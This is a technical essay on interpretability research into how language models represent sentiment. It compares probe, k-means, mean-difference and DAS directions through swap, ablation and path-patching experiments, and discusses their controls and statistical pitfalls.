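The ideal probe depends on how real reviews scatter around the two typical states. Suppose that within each class, coordinates 1 and 2 are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The best linear classifier then weights each of them by the difference between the class means divided by the variance, which gives 8/0.5² = 32 for coordinate 1 and 2/1² = 2 for coordinate 2. Coordinate 3 never varies, so it gets no weight.

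The two classes lie about 16 standard deviations apart along (32, 2, 0), and the probe misclassifies fewer than one review in a trillion. Swapping along this direction changes the hostile state to roughly (4.09, −0.49, 0). The probe's score now matches the favourable review's, but z has risen only to −1.48, a quarter of the way to +3.

The shortfall arises mainly because the output is only about a quarter as sensitive to the probe direction as to the mean difference (0.19 against 0.73). The states differ almost as much along the probe direction as along the mean difference (8.11 against 8.25). The probe relies heavily on coordinate 1 because its small scatter makes it useful for classification, but this coordinate has no influence on z.

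The probe in this example is also far more accurate than the model, because the sign of z depends on coordinate 2 alone, which has the right sign for only 84% of reviews. A gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, like the one Di Palma and colleagues measured in the smaller Llama models, could in principle arise this way.

How well the swap works depends only on the later layers. If those layers computed z = 3h₁ instead, the same probe would be just as accurate, but a swap using it would produce slightly more than the full effect (24.3 compared with 24).

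### The same problem in trained models

Arora and colleagues tested the ideal-probe formula, called linear discriminant analysis, on the Pythia models along with other methods. They scored each method by how much a swap changed the logit difference between two candidate words, using the best site in each layer and averaging over layers and tasks. In Pythia-1B, swaps along the mean difference scored 3.17 and those along an ordinary linear probe 3.66. The discriminant direction scored 0.29, not much above the 0.03 for a random direction.

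These published scores include the error with token positions, which is one likely reason for the low result. Another is that the formula divides by estimates of the scatter along every direction. Arora and colleagues had 400 training examples per task, which is too few to make those estimates for this model's states, which have 2,048 entries each.

Emneby and colleagues analyse this problem for regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. They describe the states by their principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the states vary independently of each other. Along each of them, the probe's weight is

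weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the states + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, known as a ridge penalty. Without the penalty, a direction along which the states hardly vary can get a huge weight, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. It only needs a slight covariance with the target, and any finite sample provides some by chance. For a direction unrelated to the target, the typical chance weight is the target's standard deviation divided by √n times that of the states, so it grows without limit as the states vary less.

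They tested this in Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". At layer 8, they replaced the projection of one person's state with that of another, the source person. They then computed the average decade digit, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to the ten digits. The swap error in the table is the mean squared difference between this average and the source person's decade digit. Without a swap, the error is 13.7.

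| Direction | Decoding error | Swap error | Variance of states along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Probe with ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Swaps along the probe that fitted the birth years best had no effect on the output. Part of that probe's accuracy came from overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But held-out accuracy does not always show whether swaps along a probe will change the output. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the probe without a penalty was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out data, yet swaps along it had almost no effect.

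The ridge probe's result is somewhat inflated, because its penalty was chosen using the swap results on the same data. However, the choice was among only about a dozen probes, each fitted without any information about the output, so the selection can't explain why one of them came within 27° of the DAS direction.

A penalty would also help in the three-number example. For a regression probe, it changes the direction in the same way as adding a constant to both variances. With a constant of 1, the weights become 8/1.25 = 6.4 and 2/2 = 1. The probe still classifies almost perfectly, and a swap along (6.4, 1, 0) raises z from −3 to +0.80, which flips the output. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the mean difference.

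However, a strong penalty is not always right. In Llama 2, increasing the penalty beyond a certain point made the swaps less effective again. The analysis also covers only regression probes, whereas sentiment probes usually predict one of two classes.

In the example, a swap along the mean difference has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state because there is only one pair. Real pairs differ from each other, so a single direction cannot match every Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz added up the effects over thousands of sites in six small models, leaving out one task to which the method does not apply. In total, swaps along the mean difference had 88% of the effect of whole-state patching.

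### Controls

Whole-state patching at the same site is the most useful comparison. If copying the entire state barely changes z, the site has little influence on its own, so a weak swap effect there is not evidence against d in particular. If copying the state changes z a lot and the swap doesn't, the site probably influences z through other directions.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison with causal questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe recovered the right answer from the last token's state about 97% of the time, while the model's own "Yes" or "No" was right only about half the time. Changing the state's projection on one direction shifted the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole state from a matching commonsense question corrected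 57% of the 42 wrong answers.

Changing the whole state at that site could therefore change the answer, even though changing it along the one direction did not. But the site was layer 27 of a model with 28 layers, and copying the whole state that close to the output will largely reproduce the other question's answer whatever the state encodes. The comparison would be more informative in a middle layer.

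The usual lower baseline is a swap along a random direction, and its effect is easy to exceed. Averaged over all possible directions, (w·d)(d·Δ) equals w·Δ divided by the number of entries in the state. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/768 of the effect of swapping the whole state, or about 0.13%. If a random swap has a large effect, the code most likely contains a mistake.

Passing this control also does not show that the content of the edit matters. The base and source hardly differ along a random direction, so the random swap barely moves the state. A fairer comparison moves the state in a random direction by the same distance as the real swap. Ding and Zhang also used a sham direction, fitted in the same way as the real one but on nonsense prompts. For sentiment, a direction fitted to shuffled labels would serve the same purpose.

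Testing on new words checks whether a direction works beyond the adjectives used to fit it. But if every prompt has the same template, the direction may still depend on that template. Tigges and colleagues therefore also took directions fitted on their film template and tested them on the Treebank phrases.

The choice of layer can also inflate the result. Tigges and colleagues report the best layer for each method. If a swap had no real effect in any of 24 layers, the best of the 24 measurements would still average about two standard errors above zero, assuming independent errors. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. To avoid the problem, researchers can choose the layer using the training pairs, then measure the effect at that layer alone on the test pairs. Ding and Zhang did something similar, choosing their probe's layer using only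 commonsense questions.

Running each pair in both directions doubles the number of results but not the amount of independent evidence, because both results come from the same two prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz keep each pair together with its reversed version when they resample to compute confidence intervals. Treating the two as separate examples would usually make the intervals too narrow.

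## What happened when sentiment directions were swapped

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran the swap test on template prompts and on phrases from real film reviews. Swapping along a linear probe's direction flipped the predicted sentiment for 86.4% of the template prompts, but for only 16.8% of the real phrases. The version they published in 2024 keeps these results and adds tests on longer reviews and more models.

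### Three ways to find a direction

The main swap tests used Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers and states of 2,048 numbers. Tigges and colleagues left out the larger Pythia-2.8B because the tests would have taken too much computing time.

The templates were the film prompts described earlier, with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. The researchers put each real phrase from the 460 Treebank pairs into the prompt "Review Text: [phrase], Review Sentiment:" and measured the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". The two tests differed in their answer words as well as their text, since the expected answers to the templates were words like "great" or "terrible".

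All the directions came from the states at the adjective in the training templates, with a separate direction for each layer. The researchers did not refit any of them for the Treebank.

One method for finding the direction d was k-means, which groups the states without using labels. The direction runs from the average of one group to the average of the other. It doesn't matter which group is positive, because reversing d leaves the swap unchanged.

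Another was logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe. It uses the labels, but no information about what the model writes.

DAS uses the model's output to find a direction. It starts from an arbitrary direction, swaps the projections of positive and negative prompts onto it at the adjective, and runs the remaining layers. It then measures how far the logit difference has moved towards the source prompt's sentiment and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to increase this movement. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the released code makes 64 passes over the training prompts.

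DAS trains on the quantity the test measures, so it should score higher than the other methods. The probe's score is better evidence of whether a direction found by decoding also affects the output.

### Results on templates and real reviews

The table gives each method's result at its best layer, with average effects as percentages of the total effect. The principal component is the direction along which the states vary most. The three-dimensional version of DAS swaps along three trained directions at once.

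| Direction | Templates: flip rate | Templates: average effect | Treebank: flip rate | Treebank: average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 71.1% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 67.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 73.9% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| DAS | 100.0% | 109.8% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 110.2% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
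| Random | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The template results come from very few prompts. Every flip rate in that column is a multiple of 1/22, and Tanyel and Ayvaz, who re-ran the code, count 22 to 28 test prompts per model. The probe therefore probably flipped 19 prompts out of 22, and k-means 16. Even if the prompts were independent, the probe's true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 95%. The ranking of the simpler methods on templates is therefore unreliable, although all of them clearly beat the random direction, which flipped none.

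The Treebank results are more reliable, because with 460 pairs the gap between DAS and the probe is far too large to be sampling error.

### Why a 30.8% effect rarely flips the answer

If a hostile phrase starts at a logit difference of −2 and its favourable partner at +2, a swap needs an effect of more than 50% to flip the answer. The probe's average effect of 30.8% moves the hostile phrase only to about −0.8, which leaves "Negative" 2.2 times as likely as "Positive", down from 7.4 times.

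The flips come from pairs that start close to zero or on which the swap has a larger effect than average. If the effects were normally distributed and every pair needed an effect of exactly 50% to flip, a flip rate of 16.8% would imply a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, with about two thirds of the pairs between 11% and 51%.

This threshold also exaggerates DAS's lead over the probe. On the Treebank, DAS had an average effect of 47.0%, close to halfway, and flipped about half the pairs. Its flip rate was 3.2 times the probe's, but its average effect was only 1.5 times as large.

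On the templates, the average effect of DAS was 1.5 times the probe's (109.8% against 71.1%), the same ratio as on real text. Both effects were well above 50%, so both methods flipped most of the template prompts.

Both directions lost about 57% of their effect when the prompts changed, and the k-means direction lost 67%. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the directions on single adjectives in one fixed sentence, while real reviewers express opinions in many other ways. For example, one reviewer in the Treebank complains that "the charms of willful eccentricity" are starting to wear thin, a criticism that no single adjective in the sentence expresses.

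The new answer words may also have contributed. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changing the template alone can greatly reduce a direction's effect. They trained DAS directions in fourteen models on the final state, just before the model computes its logits. Sentiment directions typically had 3.35 times the total effect when tested on the template they were trained on, but 0.83 times when trained on the film template and tested on a different one.

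Swapping along more directions did not recover the loss. In Pythia-1.4B, going from one dimension to three left the effect of DAS on the templates almost unchanged but reduced it on the Treebank from 47.0% to 35.9%. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small and took it as evidence that different sentiment tasks share a single direction. But the extra dimensions may have fitted peculiarities of the templates. In that case, real reviews could still involve further directions that hardly vary in the templates.

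### Similar directions with different effects

Tigges and colleagues describe the directions found by the different methods as noisy approximations of the same direction, because their cosine similarities are high. The table gives these similarities for the first layer of five models. Random directions had cosine similarities of at most 0.05 with the others.

| Model | Probe and DAS | Probe and k-means | k-means and DAS | Probe and mean difference |
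|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.871 | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.991 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.861 | 0.951 | 0.824 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.803 | 0.685 | 0.585 | 1.000 |
| StableLM 3B | 0.688 | 0.476 | 0.295 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.511 | 0.458 | 0.550 | 0.814 |

The description fits the probe and mean-difference directions, which are almost identical in four of the models and had similar effects in the swap tests. A strong penalty on the probe's weights would produce this kind of agreement. The description fits the other pairs less well. In StableLM 3B, a model from Stability AI, the k-means and DAS directions are 73° apart. They are far more similar than two random directions would be, but closer to perpendicular than to identical.

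None of these cosines comes from Pythia-1.4B, the model used for the main swaps. They were also measured at the first layer, whereas directions fitted on templates usually worked best on the Treebank near the middle of a model. The directions may have been more or less similar at the layers that produced the published results.

Even a cosine of 0.861 leaves room for very different effects. It corresponds to an angle of about 31°, so the DAS direction in Pythia-2.8B can be written as

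DAS direction = 0.861 p + 0.509 q

where p is the probe direction and q is some direction at right angles to it. As before, the effect of a swap along d is roughly (w·d)(d·Δ), where w is the output's sensitivity to each entry of the state and Δ is the difference between the two states. If the reviews do not differ along q, the effect of swapping along the DAS direction is about

(0.861 w·p + 0.509 w·q)(0.861 p·Δ)

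If the output is 1.8 times as sensitive to q as to p, this is 1.53 times the probe's effect, which matches the ratio on the Treebank. A modest extra sensitivity along q could therefore explain the whole lead of DAS. DAS favours such a component because it is trained on the output, which k-means and logistic regression don't use.

The direction with the largest effect on the output is not always the best for classification. Tigges and colleagues projected words and word fragments from ordinary web pages onto each direction, took the 0.1% at each extreme, and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. In StableLM 3B, the probe direction matched GPT-4's labels more often than the DAS direction did (90.7% against 83.6%). The probe was also slightly ahead in GPT-2 small (89% against 86% in the paper's 2023 version), but DAS was ahead in Gemma 2B (92.9% against 88.6%).

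The researchers doubt that they found a universal sentiment direction. Their direction might be only the main component shared by several directions that the model uses for different sentiment tasks, and they suspect it would split into more specific ones. That would help explain why a direction fitted on film templates had less effect on other text.

The researchers also considered whether "positive" and "negative" might have separate directions. Alongside the sentiment direction y, they found a direction x for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. One can then call x + y the positive direction and x − y the negative one, or start with those two and derive x and y. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

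### Removing the direction from whole texts

In a second experiment, Tigges and colleagues used directional ablation, which removes variation along the direction instead of swapping it. They set each state's projection on the DAS direction to an average value at every token and in every layer of Pythia-2.8B, so later layers could not restore the lost information along the same direction.

The experiment used Treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction lowered accuracy to 62% and shrank the logit difference by 71%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, which suggests that the model partly relies on sentiment information gathered at punctuation marks.

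The effect was larger on full-length reviews, most of them several sentences long. The researchers took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the accuracy above chance, even though the direction had been fitted on only a few dozen adjectives in one template.

Ablating random directions in the Treebank test changed accuracy and the logit difference by less than 1%. As with swaps, this control is weak because states hardly vary along a random direction. A better control would ablate a direction unrelated to sentiment along which states vary as much as they do along the sentiment direction. Accuracy on the IMDB set also can't distinguish a model that answers "Positive" to every review from one that can no longer detect sentiment and guesses, since both would score about 50%.

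The experiment gives little evidence about any particular layer, since it altered all of them at once. It also used the DAS direction, so it does not show what would happen if the researchers ablated the probe direction.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that many of their interventions do not account for all of the model's performance. They suggest that sentiment may be spread across several components and layers, or that later parts of the model may compensate for the intervention. They also warn that using small datasets with many possible settings and measures always risks making results look stronger than they are, but the Treebank tests and the agreement across models made them more confident.

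### The 2026 re-run

The 109.8% for DAS on the templates is puzzling because changing one number per state moved the output further than replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the runs behind this figure swapped at every position of a layer.

Copying the layer's whole state at every position from the source run reproduces the source's output, an effect of exactly 100%, because the later layers compute the output only from those states. An effect of 109.8% is therefore more than copying the complete states can produce. DAS can exceed 100% because its training rewards any increase in the effect, even past that point.

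Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how reliable the excess was by running the original code on seven models, training DAS from three random starting points in each. As in the original study, they report the best layer, and their 95% bands account for that selection.

| Model | Layers | Average effect | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 83.2% | 62.1% to 102.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 109.9% | 80.6% to 132.8% |
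| Pythia-410M | 24 | 198.8% | 91.9% to 271.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 84.1% | 56.3% to 108.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 114.7% | 85.0% to 137.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 32 | 124.9% | 81.8% to 160.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 79.0% | 69.5% to 87.3% |

For Pythia-1.4B, the band contains both the published 109.8% and 100%, the effect of swapping the whole layer. The original result is therefore repeatable, but it is not evidence that swapping the trained direction reliably has a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the direction had a clearly smaller effect than swapping the whole layer.

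Pythia-410M is harder to interpret. Its band includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts. Without that correction, the band runs from 104.8% to 262.3%. Tanyel and Ayvaz disclose that they chose the type of band after seeing the first run for this model and for Pythia-160M. The three runs for Pythia-410M agreed to within half a percentage point, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, not the training.

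The same model, Pythia-410M, also overshot without a trained direction. Copying the whole state at only the adjective and the verb had an effect of up to 121.7%, while the maximum for each of the other six models was between 98.3% and 100.0%. Mixing states from two reviews can evidently push this model's output further than either review does alone, which may partly explain its extreme DAS result.

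The re-run covered only DAS on the film templates. The probe's flip rates and all the Treebank results still come from the original experiments in Pythia-1.4B.

### How much of the layer's effect the probe direction carries

The re-run also provides a reference point for the probe. If the Treebank swaps covered every position too, as the script for the published table suggests, copying all the layer's states would have had a 100% effect there as well. It would also have flipped every pair, because the researchers kept only phrases the model classified correctly.

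Swapping the whole state of any layer would change the output, whether or not a probe can decode sentiment from that layer, because everything the later layers compute depends on its states. Swapping only along the probe direction is more informative because it shows how much of the effect a single direction accounts for. This swap had 71.1% of the whole layer's effect on the templates and 30.8% on real phrases.

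On real phrases, swapping along the probe direction had an average effect about 300 times that of swapping along a random direction, so the output depends on the projection onto the probe direction. But most of the difference between a favourable and a hostile phrase reached the output through other directions in the same layer, or through combinations of directions that a swap along one of them cannot reproduce.

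These results come from small models. Tigges and colleagues report swaps along sentiment directions in models of up to about two billion parameters. Their ablation experiments used a model with 2.8 billion, and the re-run stopped at 1.4 billion. All the models in the re-run were pretrained without instruction tuning. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested sentiment directions in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but above 1.4 billion they did so only at the final state. Those tests cannot show how much a middle layer of a large model relies on the direction that a probe finds there.

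## Which layers, words and prompts make the model use sentiment

Swapping a direction at every position in a layer shows how much the output depends on that direction, but not which words supply the sentiment. To identify those words, researchers change the state at only one word in one layer. The effect can rise or fall steeply with depth while a probe's accuracy barely changes.

### Two curves over depth

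In GPT-2 small, the k-means clusters that Tigges and colleagues fitted at each layer stayed accurate until the last layer. At layer 11 they matched the sentiment of 92% of the unseen adjectives and all of the verbs, but after layer 12 these figures dropped to 33% and 58%. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, accuracy was at least 83% at every layer before the last.

The last layer may still encode sentiment despite the final drop. K-means finds only the main division among the states, and in that layer the division may depend more on which token comes next.

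Changing the state at a word such as "loved" can affect the model's next word only if attention in a later layer copies something from that word's position to another. Changing the state at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which this can happen.

Suppose attention copies sentiment from "loved" to the final "is" in layers 8 and 10, and that these contributions add, making up 30% and 20% of the total effect. Replacing the state at "loved" with the corresponding state from a negative review then has 50% of the total effect after layer 7, 20% after layer 8 and 0% after layer 10. A probe at "loved" could be equally accurate at all three points, because attention copies information without erasing the original.

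At the final position, the effect of copying instead increases through the layers, from none with the initial vector for "is" to the full effect with the state after the last layer.

If two prompts are the same length, copying the states at every position in a layer from one prompt to the other produces the total effect, regardless of the layer. So when one word loses influence between two layers, other positions must make up the difference.

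Tigges and colleagues tested sentiment directions from their film templates on Treebank phrases followed by "Overall the movie was very", and compared the logits of "good" and "bad". In six models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2B, swapping activations along these directions tended to work best near the middle layers. They argue that a direction that merely reflected the initial word vectors should work best in the first or last layer, so the middle layers may represent sentiment more abstractly.

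If these swaps covered every position, as those behind the published figures did, swapping any layer in full would have the same 100% effect. The peak in the middle layers would then show where the fitted direction captured the largest share of that effect, not that those layers matter more than the others.

### The path through one review

Tanyel and Ayvaz traced part of the route that sentiment takes through Qwen2.5-0.5B by copying the whole state at single words between paired reviews. A typical prompt was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". They averaged each effect over 50 pairs, copying in both directions. The table gives some of the results, with the model's 24 layers numbered from zero.

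| Word | Layer | Share of the total effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet" | 2 | 50% | 47–54% |
| "sweet" | 8 | 54% | 51–57% |
| "cherished" | 10 | 10% | 9–11% |
| "I" (before "cherished") | 16 | about 0% | at most 0.04% |
| "is" (the final word) | last | 100% | exact |

These are generous estimates for the words inside the sentence, because Tanyel and Ayvaz copied each word's state both alone and together with the state at one other position, then used whichever had the larger effect on the training pairs.

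At layer 2, the adjective and the verb each had about half of the effect. The adjective kept its full share up to layer 8, and the verb had lost most of its share by layer 10. The selected figures don't show whether the verb lost its influence earlier than the adjective or whether both lost it between layers 8 and 10.

Another prompt described hearing a doctor mention vaccination and ended with "I felt very". Copying the state at "very" in layer 12 had no measurable effect (at most 4%). The state at that last word evidently did not yet contain the information that decides the answer, even though layer 12 is more than halfway through the network. Swapping only the state at the final position would therefore fail to change the output at that layer, even if the model uses the information later.

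The same researchers traced a grammatical feature in more detail in Pythia-1B and found that it moves through intermediate words. A sentence that starts with "No" can contain "ever" later, while the same sentence with "The" usually can't. Copying the state had the largest effect at "No" or "The" up to layer 3, at the word "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. In layers 6 to 8, copying the state at "No" or "The" produced at most 6% of the total effect.

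### Sentiment gathered at nouns and commas

Similarly, Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment at words and punctuation marks that express no opinion themselves, a pattern the researchers call the summarization motif.

They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, while working out which attention heads produce the answer to the film prompts. Each layer in this model has twelve attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much information to take from each position. A label like 7.1 gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

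Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only the signal passing from one part of the model to another, and arrived at a circuit of nine heads:

- Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", in "This movie is".
- Heads 8.5 and 9.10 copy it from that "movie" to the final "is".
- Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 copy it directly from the adjective and the verb to "is".
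- Head 9.2 takes it from both "movie" and the adjective.

Patching the signal that heads 7.1 and 7.5 send through "movie" to heads 8.5 and 9.2 had a small effect, shifting the logit difference by 7% and 4%.

The circuit also explains how the two curves can diverge in this model. Only one of its nine heads, 11.9, is in the last layer. Its effect fell below the researchers' original 5% threshold, and they added it only after lowering the threshold. The adjectives and verbs therefore probably have little influence left by the last layer, but the clusters still classify nearly all of them correctly there.

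To test the role of the sentiment direction, the researchers patched the circuit at the adjective and the verb. Patching along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the predictions, and patching along all directions flipped 97%. The logit difference changed by an average of 54.8% and 75%, respectively. These must be shares of the total effect, since a 75% drop from the starting value would leave most predictions unflipped. On these template prompts, the sentiment direction accounts for about three quarters of the circuit's effect at the two words. The remaining quarter flipped many more predictions because it pushed them past the halfway point, where the logit difference changes sign.

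### How much goes through the commas

Punctuation mattered more in a harder task. In one prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them whenever possible, while Jack loves parties and joins them whenever possible. They are invited to a grand gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model should continue with a word like "excited" for Jack and "nervous" for Carl. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task.

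Tigges and colleagues wanted to separate the sentiment that comes directly from phrases like "Jack loves parties" from the sentiment stored at the punctuation after them. They patched value vectors, which attention multiplies by its weights and adds up. They kept the attention weights at their original values so that the model couldn't attend less to the altered positions.

In this model, the punctuation contributed about as much to the logit difference as the phrases did. Reversing the phrases' value vectors while holding those of the commas and periods fixed lowered the logit difference by 38%. Reversing only those of the commas and periods lowered it by 37%, and reversing all value vectors lowered it by 75%.

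The attention heads that matter most for the final word "very" get their information mainly from the repeated name "Jack" and from "feels". Those two words get it mainly from the comma after the phrase about Jack's feelings. A probe could plausibly find sentiment at the verb, the comma, the name and the final word, but the model uses it in different layers at each position.

Punctuation mattered more when more text followed the opinion. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, such as ones about a character's hat, after each phrase. With no extra text, reversing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of reversing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The result comes from one kind of story, and the researchers regard it as only a first step. But it suggests that a probe fitted at opinion words could be in the wrong place for long texts.

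They repeated the main experiment in six other models. A change beyond −100% means that the average logit difference changed sign.

| Model | Phrases only | Commas and periods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral 7B | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma 2B | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma 7B | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen 1.8B | −71% | −72% | −181% |
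| Qwen 7B | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Models differ a lot in how much they rely on the punctuation and on the phrases. Mistral 7B relied far more on the punctuation, while Gemma 2B relied far more on the phrases. In all six additional models, the effect of reversing everything was 26 to 77 percentage points larger than the two separate effects combined. The neat split in Pythia-2.8B is therefore the exception. In the other models, the effect of one position depends on what the other positions contain, so it has no fixed share of the total.

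Ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered Pythia-2.8B's accuracy on real film-review sentences from 100% to 82%. Replacing the entire state at each comma with the average comma state lowered it to 81%. The logit difference fell by 18% in the first case and 17% in the second, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas account for almost half of the sentiment direction's contribution, because removing the direction at every position lowered accuracy by 38 points and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18. The commas' share is smaller when measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% when they removed the direction everywhere and by only about a quarter as much when they removed it at commas. Accuracy makes the share look larger because it can't fall much below the 50% expected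 from guessing, which limits the loss from removing the direction everywhere. With the direction removed at commas, the model still classified four out of five sentences correctly.

### Early and late layers

Some researchers assign stages of sentiment processing to particular layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* tested whether early layers detect sentiment words and middle layers adjust their sentiment to the context. The experiments supported the idea about early layers. Replacing the internal values at a sentiment word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, where the effect varied much less across contexts than in the later layers (0.038 on average, compared with 0.356).

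The context tests used 8,000 sentence pairs. Some added a negation or sarcasm, and others changed the genre, because a word like "haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy. About half of the context types had their strongest effect in layer 11, the last layer, and the rest had theirs in layers 0 to 2. The paper concludes that GPT-2 takes context into account mainly in layers 8 to 11.

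This conclusion is weak because the study measured outcomes with a probe on the final layer, and patching that layer directly changes the states the probe classifies. The reported counts also conflict, since seven of the 15 types are said to peak in the first three layers, but 13 are said to have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their three strongest.

At least some of this work happens earlier, since GPT-2 small has already begun to adjust sentiment for negations like "I would not hesitate" by layer 3. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in that layer that responds to "hesitate" after a negation. One of its main inputs is an attention head in layer 1 that connects "hesitate" to the preceding "not", and its output vector is unusually well aligned with the sentiment direction.

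Venkatesh (2026) claims in *Negative Before Positive* that models process bad news in earlier layers than good news. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 100 situations, each in a good, a bad and a neutral version. For example, someone is accepted into a PhD program, is rejected from it, or just receives an email about it. Venkatesh ran the neutral version, replaced the states in one layer with those from the good or the bad version, and measured whether the model's next-word prediction leaned towards words like "congratulations" or ones like "okay" and "sorry". The layer with the largest effect was typically 53–66% of the way through the model for good news and 14–27% for bad news.

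This difference is hard to interpret without knowing which positions the patches covered. If they covered all positions of two equally long prompts, patching any layer would have the same effect. If they covered only the last position, patching early layers should have had little effect, because little sentiment information would have reached that position yet.

The early peak for bad news might come from how the study picks the peak. It defines the effect as the change in the score and selects the layer with the highest value. Bad news lowers the score, so if the calculation kept the minus sign, the highest value would be at the layer where the patch had the least effect, which would often be an early layer.

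Apart from "sorry", the score's negative words are neutral ones like "okay", "noted" and "received", so it measures something closer to congratulation than to sentiment. Good and bad news may still affect the output at different layers, but these results don't establish that. Swapping positive reviews with negative ones would not reveal such a difference, because it removes one sentiment and adds the other at the same time.

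### The same sentiment under different prompts

What the prompt asks for also affects whether a model uses a word's sentiment, and in which direction. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, gave GPT-2 prompts like "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The correct continuation is a word like "bad", although the only opinion in the text is favourable.

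The researchers found two competing mechanisms. Attention heads 10.1 and 10.4 take information from "good" and make the model more likely to repeat it. A separate circuit of heads and MLPs combines "good" with the label "Negative" and makes the opposite more likely. When the researchers weakened the influence of "good" on heads 10.1 and 10.4, or strengthened the influence of the label on the other circuit, the model reversed the sentiment more often while still changing little else in the text.

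Heads 10.1 and 10.4 have the same numbers as two heads in Tigges and colleagues' circuit that copy sentiment directly to the final word. If both teams used GPT-2 small, these are the same heads. In an ordinary review they help the model match the reviewer's sentiment, but in this prompt they push its output away from the correct answer.

Such prompts complicate a swap test. Replacing the state at "good" with the state at "bad" should make one mechanism favour "bad" and the other favour "good". These changes could largely cancel in the logit difference, even though both mechanisms use the word's sentiment. A researcher who expects the output to match the new sentiment might also count a real effect as a failure.

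Prompts that ask for the same thing can differ in how much sentiment influences the answer. In *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why small changes in wording affect how well models classify sentiment, using sparse autoencoders to identify the features involved and trace the circuit that produces the answer. The models encoded sentiment consistently across prompts, but some prompts activated the circuit more strongly than others. Amplifying the circuit's features while the model ran improved its answers across various datasets, prompt templates and languages.

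Here the model encodes sentiment equally well in two cases but uses it more in one. This may help explain why the 3B Llama model that Di Palma and colleagues tested answered much better when it reasoned first.

The improvement from amplification fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a biased prompt could produce the same result. Suppose one wording adds 1 to the logit difference for every review, while the review's sentiment adds or subtracts 0.8. The logit difference is then 1.8 for positive reviews and 0.2 for negative ones, so the model calls every review positive. Doubling the contribution of sentiment changes these values to 2.6 and −0.6, which makes both answers correct, even though the circuit was no weaker than under a neutral wording. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they observed differences in the activation of the circuit itself.

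A swap test under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts. The Treebank swaps measure how much Pythia-1.4B relies on a direction when it fills in "Review Sentiment:". The same direction in the same layer might matter more or less when the model writes the next sentence of the review.

### When several layers and positions share the work

Copying all of a layer's states from one review to another reproduces the first review's output, whichever layer is used. The claim that "layer 10 determines the output" is therefore literally true of every layer, and it is informative only when it is about a particular position or direction. For example, copying the state at "sweet" in layer 8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had about half of the total effect.

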